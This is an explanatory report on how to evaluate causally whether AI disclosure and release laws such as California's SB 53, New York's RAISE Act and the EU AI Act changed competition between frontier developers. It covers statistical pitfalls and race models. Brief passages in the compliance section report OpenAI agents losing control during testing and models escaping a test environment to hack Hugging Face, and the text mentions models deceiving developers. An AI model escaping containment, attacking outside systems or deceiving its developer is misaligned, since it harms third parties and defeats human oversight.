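# Quasi-experimental evaluation of disclosure and release rules for AI developers

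## What the question is and why few developers make it hard

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other duties, the largest AI developers must publish a report on each new model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments before deploying it, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Did the law make those developers release models later, sooner or with less testing? All three are plausible. Writing a report takes time, which would delay releases. A developer that wanted to avoid writing one had a reason to release its model before the law took effect. And a developer that must publish its test results may decide to run fewer tests.

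Quasi-experimental evaluation is a family of methods for answering such questions from records of what companies did. Economists routinely use them to study laws that affect hundreds or thousands of firms, but laws for AI developers affect only a handful.

SB 53 is a disclosure rule: a requirement that a developer publish or report information about its models, tests, safety plans or incidents. A release rule is a requirement or official request that governs when, to whom or in what steps a developer makes a model available. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes two from June 2026, a US directive that forced a model already on sale off the market and an executive order that set up a standing government review of frontier models (the most capable of their day) before release. In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a limited group first and to wider groups later. Developers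 also do this unprompted. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview to twelve launch partners and some 40 other organisations in April 2026 and to roughly 150 more in June, as Mosk (2026) recounts in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

Competitive behaviour means the actions a developer takes with rivals in mind, such as release timing, testing time, pricing, secrecy and changes to safety commitments. A covered developer is one that the rule under study applies to.

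Imposing a rule on randomly chosen developers would be the cleanest way to learn what it does, but governments do not assign AI laws that way. A quasi-experimental study instead uses a start date, size threshold or border that separates developers, or periods, that would otherwise have behaved alike. The June directive created such a separation by cutting off every customer from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, whether or not they wanted to stop using it. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who lost the model and got it back, and compared them with 8,908 who had used another Anthropic model but never Fable 5.

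### Effects and counterfactuals

One measure of competitive behaviour is the release interval, the time between a developer's successive major model releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, according to Mosk, which gives intervals of 70 and 42 days. *Think Fast* (2026) lists the three Opus releases of 2025 in May, August and November, about three months apart. Anthropic's releases therefore came faster after the law than before it, but we can't tell whether the law affected their pace without knowing how fast they would have come otherwise.

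Statisticians define the problem using two potential outcomes for each covered developer in each period. Y(1) is the release interval with the rule in force, and Y(0) is what the interval would have been in the same months without the rule. The effect of the rule on that developer is Y(1) − Y(0). For Anthropic's second interval of 2026, Y(1) is 42 days, but nobody can observe Y(0), the counterfactual. If Y(0) was 35 days, the rule lengthened the interval by 7 days, and if it was 60, the rule shortened it by 18.

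Most designs in use aim to estimate the average effect on the covered, which is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the developers the rule covered. This average does not measure how a small start-up not covered by the rule would respond to the same duty.

An obvious shortcut is to let uncovered developers stand in for the counterfactual. Simple algebra shows what the shortcut yields:

covered average − uncovered average = average effect on the covered + (average Y(0) of the covered − average Y(0) of the uncovered)

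The term in brackets is the gap that would have existed between the two groups anyway. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) scored companies on how much they disclose. Signatories of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, scored above the mean. Signing may have made them more open, or companies that were already open may have found it easy to sign. Developers of open models and companies that sell mainly to other businesses also scored above the mean, so the signatories could have been ahead for reasons unrelated to the Code.

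Scoring ten thousand companies would measure that gap more precisely but would not show what caused it. This is a problem of identification, meaning the assumptions needed to infer a causal effect from data. Mosk studied how early access to Mythos Preview changed the number of software flaws that companies disclosed, using Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models, as the main comparison group. The study assumes that without early access, the proportional difference between the two groups' disclosures would have stayed constant. The groups moved together in the months before access, which supports the assumption, but no one can test it directly for the months after.

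### Chance

Statistical inference measures how far chance could have moved the estimate, assuming the identifying assumptions hold. The meaning of "chance" is not obvious here, because an analyst may have data on every AI developer rather than a sample. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) distinguishes two sources of chance. In the model-based view, chance affects the outcomes, for example when a training run fails or a launch slips by a week. In the design-based view, chance determines which units the rule covers. The design-based view fits poorly with a law that selects developers by revenue and computing power.

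The analyst usually starts with a null hypothesis, most often that the rule had no effect. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one obtained. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence against the null.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studied how developers revise their safety frameworks, the documents in which they state how they will handle dangerous capabilities. It measured the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the company's own account of the revision. The share was 70% across three revisions that the company had described in prose and 61% across five for which it had published an itemised list. Under the null hypothesis, the form of the account makes no difference, so the labels "prose" and "itemised" are interchangeable. There are 56 ways to choose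 which three of the eight revisions are labelled "prose", and about one in eight of them gives a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.13). This is weak evidence of a difference. The p-value is often misread as a 13% chance that the null hypothesis is true.

A confidence interval gives more information than a p-value. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of programmers' proposed code changes that were merged into a project within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Roughly, the interval contains the effects that the data cannot rule out. More exactly, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes a gain of four points, so the study does not prove that the model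 made no difference. The programmers already had about 93% of their proposals merged before the model came out, which left the share little room to rise. Evaluations of AI laws will produce many intervals that include zero, most of them wider than Hua's.

### Four difficulties

They will be wider, first, because there are so few developers. Worldwide, Zhu found twelve developers that had published a safety framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and only seven with two labelled versions to compare. Adding uncovered companies to the data does not solve this problem. Alvarez and colleagues show that the number of covered units matters, whatever their share of the total, and that conventional standard errors can be far too small when that number is low. If only one developer is covered, its one outcome is used to estimate the effect, which leaves nothing to show how much that outcome would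 have varied by chance. The analyst has to get this information either from uncovered developers in the same months or from the covered developer's own past. Each of the other three difficulties makes one or both of these sources less reliable.

The record is short. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the Opus line had three releases in 2025 and three more by the end of May 2026. The start date also doesn't divide the record cleanly. California's governor signed the act on 29 September 2025 (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law?*), so companies had three months to adjust before it bound them. Economists call such early adjustment anticipation, and there is some sign of it in Anthropic's compliance framework. Zhu notes that the framework's changelog starts in December 2025, shortly before the act took effect, and that its commitment to justify any material update within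 thirty days follows the act's wording almost verbatim. Other measures have followed since January. The directive and executive order came in June, and on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, as Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) note in *Studying AI Act Mentions*. Any of these measures could explain a change in behaviour in the autumn of 2026.

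Developers also react to one another. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four frontier laboratories released major models, each briefly taking top places on benchmarks before the next overtook it, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). SB 53 had been signed by then but had not yet taken effect. The laboratories may have been rushing to release models before the reporting duty began, or competing as they would have under any law, and the dates alone are consistent with both explanations. The following February, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other.

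Reactions of this kind undermine the notation, because writing Y(0) for an uncovered developer assumes that its behaviour does not depend on what the rule does to its rivals. Suppose a rule delays a covered developer's next model by 20 days, and an uncovered rival, now under less pressure, takes ten days longer as well. A comparison of the two shows a delay of ten days, half the true effect. If the rival instead releases its model ten days earlier to exploit the opening, the comparison shows 30 days. An effect on developers that a rule does not cover is called a spillover, and it can occur without competition. *PrivAudit* (2026), a study of website privacy policies, found that 43.1% of sites outside the scope of California's consumer privacy law mentioned the law anyway. If uncovered AI developers likewise copy the documents that covered ones must publish, a comparison between the groups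 will understate the disclosure rule's effect.

The technology was also changing quickly before any of these rules existed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. If the growth were steady, an analyst could extend the earlier trend and measure departures from it, but the pace has changed. When METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, it estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that take people nearly five hours. That was above an already exponential trend. The Opus release dates pose the same problem. If the analyst extends the 2025 pace of one release about every three months, 2026 looks like a sharp acceleration under the law. If the pace was already quickening, the same dates are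 compatible with no effect, or even with a delay. Six releases are too few to determine which assumption is right.

### What anyone has estimated so far

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, judged it "too early to assess in detail" how new requirements in the European Union, South Korea and California would affect risk management or actual outcomes. California's SB 53 had then been in effect for about a month. The report adds that governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

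As of early December 2026, no published study appears to offer a causal estimate of how a disclosure or release rule changed competition between frontier developers. The closest is a side result in Zhu. In their own accounts, companies failed to identify 60% of material changes across three framework revisions completed before 1 January 2026, and 67% across five completed after it. The new duty to justify such changes therefore coincided with no improvement, but Zhu states that so few revisions "support no causal claim", and the result concerns candour about a document, not release timing or testing. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than five million records on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and found few explicit references to the EU's AI Act, but their count included no comparison that could isolate an effect. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues,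 2026), written a year after SB 53 passed, treats the law mainly as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Measuring the law's effect on the companies would need a separate study.

Causal estimates do exist for the users of developers' models. Mosk found that firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. This is an effect of a staged release, but Anthropic chose that release itself, and the effect was mostly on the firms that used the model. Hua measured the effect of a government's release rule, also on users. Both studies could use dated public records of work by hundreds of firms or thousands of programmers. Neither measured whether OpenAI or Google changed its own release plans in response.

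## The disclosure and release rules that can be studied

As of early December 2026, three binding disclosure rules apply to frontier developers: California's SB 53, California's AB 2013 on training data, and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. New York and Illinois have passed laws much like SB 53 that take effect in January 2027. The main release rule, a US executive order from June 2026, is voluntary. It is a standing rule, unlike the orders the US government sent to individual companies that month.

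| Rule | Who it covers | What changed | Dates | Maximum penalty | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents | Introduced 7 January 2025; signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Large developers with smaller ones, before and after January 2026 |
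| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Similar documents in more detail; incident reports within 72 hours | Introduced 5 March 2025; signed 19 December 2025; due in force 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | The same developers before and after the stricter deadline |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure to the state; later a framework and a yearly independent audit | Sent to governor 26 June 2026; signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | The same developers before and after audits begin |
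| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians, whatever their size | Post a summary of training data | Introduced January 2024; signed 28 September 2024; in force 1 January 2026 | None of its own | Small developers before and after January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; risk assessment for the largest models | Proposed April 2021; signed June 2024; duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Signatories of the Code of Practice with other providers; new models with older ones |
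| US Executive Order 14409 | Frontier developers that agree to take part | Government review of up to 30 days before release | Signed June 2026 | None | Participants with non-participants, if their names become public |

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These definitions come from the act's text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025).

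Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a new model, listing the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

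Large developers must also publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including how they define dangerous capabilities and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They decide what the framework says but must then follow it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The act imposes no waiting period. A developer can publish its report on the day of release and include it in a system card, the technical document that companies already issue with new models. It can also give a model to outside testers before publishing anything, because the act's definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. Any delay that SB 53 causes in releases must therefore come from the work of preparing the report or from reluctance to publish its contents.

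The public does not see everything developers disclose. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and all frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the same office. These summaries and reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office must publish anonymised incident totals each year from 1 January 2027.

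The definition of an incident is narrow too. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts separately, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. Many such events could fall outside the reporting duty, so a low count of incident reports would be poor evidence of safe conduct.

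Developers could not have anticipated the law's disclosure duties as early as the bill's introduction suggests. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 but added those duties only in July, a month after a state expert group published its final report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Assembly amended the bill again on 5 September, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and passed it a week later. An analyst who starts the anticipation period in January would therefore include six months in which the bill contained no disclosure duties.

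Starting it in July is also a problem, because developers had reason to expect some law well before they knew what it would contain. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and set up the expert group in its place (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025).

### Counting the covered developers

Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under SB 53 and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold and that this threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Both statements can be true only if the companies had started training runs that meet the threshold but had not finished them.

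The claim about compute is wrong. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, before SB 53 became law. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train it, five times the threshold. The act also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model's total rises if its developer keeps training it.

An analyst can label four developers "covered" with some confidence, and three more might be. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published frameworks for complying with the act. xAI passes the compute test on Epoch's estimate, and it very probably passes the revenue test because it merged with the social network X in March 2025 and affiliates' revenue counts. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all earn far more than $500 million, but they rarely publish how much compute they use. Google almost certainly exceeds the compute threshold,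 while the other three are less certain.

Mislabelling one developer matters in a group this small. Suppose SB 53 lengthens every covered developer's release interval by 20 days, but one of the five developers an analyst treats as uncovered is in fact covered. The comparison group's average then rises by 4 days, and the estimated effect falls to 16 days. New York may help analysts identify the covered developers, since large developers there will have to file disclosure statements with a new state office.

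### Compliance and enforcement

A developer covered by a rule may not comply with it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including cyber offence and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then assigned no tiers to GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal framework, but the Midas Project notes that that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53.

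If the allegation is right, comparing covered and uncovered developers estimates the effect of being subject to SB 53 when compliance is incomplete. Full compliance could have a larger or different effect. Dropping OpenAI from the data for non-compliance would remove one of perhaps four clear cases and select developers by how they responded to the law.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance and is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety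 Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on either claim. California does not appear to have sought SB 53's $1 million penalties from anyone so far.

Developers may also have doubted that the state laws would last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it found too burdensome, and a draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would override some state AI laws for three years. The bill would still leave many state AI laws in place, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). A developer that expected SB 53 not to last had less reason to reorganise its releases around it, so a small response in 2026 could understate the effect of a law that developers expected to last.

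### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a partial release rule. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The technology industry lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the fines by 90%. By July 2026, law firms were describing the act in its amended form, as in Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

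For six months, developers faced a possible limit on releases in New York while California was completing a disclosure law. Any unusual release timing in the second half of 2025 could be a response to either state's legislation.

Illinois went further than both states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Levi and colleagues date Governor JB Pritzker's signature to 6 July 2026, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that he signed on a Monday, which fits the 6th. An error of one day can spoil a study of how markets reacted on the day of the signing.

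An analyst can't use the different dates of the three state laws to compare states, because each developer has one release schedule for the whole country and the laws cover nearly the same companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If passed, they would add duties for the same handful of companies but few new companies to study.

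Researchers can use the later laws to study particular duties. New York will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and Illinois will add audits in 2028, when most of the companies will already have published frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the three laws, so any effect of the audits would be in addition to the effect of that core. The effect of New York's shorter deadline will be hard to isolate, because the New York and Illinois laws both start on 1 January 2027.

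### Training data and the European duties

AB 2013 covers far more developers than SB 53 does because it has no compute or revenue threshold. Developers must post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system that was released on or after 1 January 2022 and is publicly available to Californians. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) notes that they must do so again after a substantial modification.

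The act lets developers comply without revealing much. It requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. It does not specify how detailed the summary must be, creates no agency to check it, and sets no penalty of its own. Two developers can therefore post documents of very different value and both argue that they have complied. xAI still sued at the end of December 2025 to have the law struck down. An analyst would have to read and score the documents before studying their effect on competition, because generic statements would give rivals nothing to react to.

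The EU's requirements overlap with those of AB 2013. Since 2 August 2025, providers placing a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training content, keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. So when AB 2013 took effect, large developers selling in Europe had already been summarising the training data of new models for five months.

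OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, so even if signatories and non-signatories were otherwise alike, comparing them would measure only the effect of agreeing to comply in a particular way.

Model release dates offer a better contrast. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so for two years the same company has some models under the full duties and others not yet under them. Comparing the two groups could show whether the act changed what companies publish about a model. The comparison is much less useful for studying release timing, because the older models were already out when the duties began. A company may also have rushed a model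 out before August 2025 to get the extra two years.

European documents are also harder to study. Brookings observes that California requires companies to post their safety frameworks publicly, whereas in the EU companies submit them privately to regulators. The EU's possible fines are larger, though. For a company with annual revenue of €500 million, the EU maximum of €15 million is 3% of revenue, about fifteen times the share that a single SB 53 penalty could take.

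### The executive order and two voluntary precedents

Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", sets a standard for frontier safety that Mondaq describes as voluntary. Developers can submit a model for a government review lasting up to 30 days before release. That is long compared with the 42 days between Anthropic's last two Opus releases in May. The review would lengthen the release interval by the full 30 days only if the company did no useful testing of its own during the review, and a company that started the review early might lose no time.

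The government has not published the framework for the review, so outsiders can't tell which models qualify, who has submitted one, or when. An analyst who compares releases before and after June 2026 is therefore estimating the effect of offering the review, without knowing which companies accepted. Companies that accept may also differ from those that decline, for example because they sell to the government or were already planning a cautious release.

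In 2019, OpenAI voluntarily released GPT-2 in stages, an early example of the practice. The model wrote unusually fluent text, and OpenAI initially withheld the full version because it feared misuse such as automated disinformation. It published a small version when it announced the model in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November.

While OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two computer scientists from Brown University published a replica in August, and Google openly released T5 in October. T5 was a language model of up to 11 billion parameters, though designed for somewhat different tasks. The episode suggests that one developer's restraint need not slow the others. It doesn't show whether that restraint made them move faster, or by how much, because nobody knows when the replica or T5 would have appeared if OpenAI had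 published everything in February.

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest recent parallel. Anthropic restricted its release in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it wanted defenders to fix those flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic staged the release by customer, rather than by model size as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Staging by customer is more useful to an analyst because it allows a comparison between firms that had the model and firms that did not, which is the comparison Mosk used. But in neither case did a rule force one developer to stage its release while a similar developer remained free to choose.

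### Why these rules make weak experiments

SB 53 partly wrote existing practice into law. The legislature found, in the text AGORA reproduces, that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Brookings reports that Anthropic endorsed the bill and said its requirements largely matched what the company was already doing. A developer that already published a framework and a system card on release day had little new to write in January 2026. Its release interval might not have changed, even if a disclosure duty would greatly delay a company that had never published anything.

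SB 53 mainly added the confidential reports, the protections for whistleblowers, the duty to justify changes to a framework, and the attorney general's power to penalise a company for breaking its own promises. The last of these could matter most, because a company that used to treat its framework as a statement of intent may weaken it once it becomes enforceable. An estimate of SB 53's effect therefore mainly measures the effect of making voluntary promises binding, and is weak evidence about the effect of imposing disclosure on companies that had made no promises.

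SB 53 and AB 2013 also took effect on the same day, 1 January 2026. A simple before-and-after comparison of large developers captures both. Small developers can help, because AB 2013 covers them and most of SB 53 does not. If other influences moved the two groups equally:

change among large developers − change among small developers = effect of SB 53 + (effect of AB 2013 on large developers − its effect on small ones)

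The term in brackets is zero only if AB 2013 affected both groups alike, which seems doubtful. Large developers face more copyright claims over their training data, so describing it publicly may be a greater burden for them. But many of them had already written a similar summary for the EU, which may have made the burden smaller. The direction of the error is therefore unclear.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, then an executive order that speeds them up and contemplates placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies (Mondaq, 2026, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). The laws do not require developers to get an audit, but they give companies reason to think stricter rules may come, as do the recommendations for new safety legislation that California published on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom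 Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The cleanest period for studying SB 53 may be January to May 2026, before the federal and state measures of the summer and autumn, but many developers will release only one or two major models in those five months.

The hardest problem is that developers' own conduct helped cause the rules. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was one of the reasons for the June executive order. The same ability gave every developer with a similar model a reason to test longer and restrict access, whether or not the government acted. Suppose a developer normally tests a model for 60 days but would have spent 90 on one this dangerous even without the order. If the order adds another 10, a before-and-after comparison shows an increase of 40 days, four times the true effect.

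Adding other developers to the comparison removes this error only if their models became equally dangerous at the same time. Usually they didn't, because the rule was prompted by the first developer whose models became that dangerous.

Companies influenced the content of the rules as well as their timing. After industry lobbying, New York dropped its prohibition on unreasonably risky releases and replaced it with disclosure duties resembling those in a California law that Anthropic had endorsed. Legislators may have ended up with duties that large developers could meet cheaply. If so, a study could correctly find that these laws barely changed competition, but that result would be a poor guide to the effect of the stricter bill that New York first passed.

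## How such rules could change competition between developers

Theoretical models differ on whether disclosure makes developers more cautious. In some, a developer that learns how strong its rivals are cuts its safety work to stay ahead, and in others it slows down. Theoretical predictions about release rules are just as unclear. Researchers who picked a theory after seeing the data could explain almost any result, so they have to state in advance which prediction they are testing.

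### When knowing about rivals raises risk

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several developers racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

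A developer's payoff is 1 if its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each developer chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium), and that level depends on what the developer knows.

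In an example with µ = 2 and e = 1, developer A has a capability of 1.5 and developer B has 1.3. If each knows only its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is half that capability, so A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.65. A wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

If a rule made both capabilities public, B would drop its precautions almost to zero and score nearly 1.3, because it values A's success no more than a disaster. To stay ahead, A would have to cut its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead, which would raise the risk of disaster to 80%. But if B's capability had been 0.3, A's lead of 1.2 would have let it choose complete safety, and publication would have cut the risk from 25% to zero.

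Averaged over all the capabilities the two developers might have, the risk is 33% when each knows only its own capability, 42% when both capabilities are public, and zero when neither developer knows even its own. With µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, private knowledge is riskier than public knowledge, at 78% compared with 67%. The danger under private knowledge comes from races in which both developers are weak, while under public knowledge it comes from races in which they are close in capability. As µ grows, races between two weak developers become rare faster than close races do, which is why disclosure looks worse when capabilities vary widely.

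SB 53 changes what rivals know by much less than this, because developers can already test each other's released AI systems. The model also assumes that the highest score always wins.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a competitor's score, then

probability that 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

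where m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the higher score wins almost every time. In their worked example, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%. Disclosure is therefore dangerous in this example only if fairly small leads usually settle the race.

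It is unclear which case describes AI. Four laboratories overtook one another within a month in late 2025, and none of their leads lasted, which suggests that m is low. But a developer will behave as if m were high if it expects that whichever company first reaches some future capability will dominate the market.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with weapons and space programmes. The United States rushed to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. With Sputnik, the United States rushed for the opposite reason. The Soviet Union openly showed what it could do, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit their theory, so the cases don't test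 it.

A wide gap between the leader and a laggard may not make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, discussing that work, note that a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

### When seeing rivals slows a race

Developers in these information models choose a safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can avoid this risk by both moving at speed g, which the paper calls pacing.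 Each firm is tempted to go faster, but in the version of the model where visibility matters, it holds back because its rival might notice and start racing too.

That threat weakens if firms can hide their progress. Suppose a rival sees a new model only when it is deployed, after a lag of L months. A firm that breaks away builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. With g = 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development.

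Pacing is impossible if the risk of disaster is low, and can last at any lag if the risk is high enough. At intermediate risk, it can last only if the lag is short. A rule that revealed internal progress earlier could therefore slow development only in that middle range. Even there, a slowdown is not guaranteed, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, since a firm that expects its rival to race may do best by racing too.

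Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that if a developer publicly reports a large shift of computing power to internal use, its competitors may speed up their own automated research. They suggest giving such details to regulators privately. They also expect some disclosures to encourage better safety practices, because developers want to look like the best in the industry.

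Rivals can't read the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires, so the summaries can neither alarm nor reassure them. These summaries are the law's most informative reports about unreleased models, but they should have little effect on competition.

### Publishing everything or binding everyone

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a much stronger form of disclosure in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models three developers during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the stakes of all three.

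A developer deciding whether to accept another month of delay compares the danger it would avoid with the ground it would lose. It accepts only if the month reduces cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from a month's head start and π the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan's numbers give 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. If one rule set the same research share for all three, no developer would lose ground by waiting, and the threshold would fall to r, which is 0.0025. The racing threshold is 33 times as high.

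Racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they spend 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

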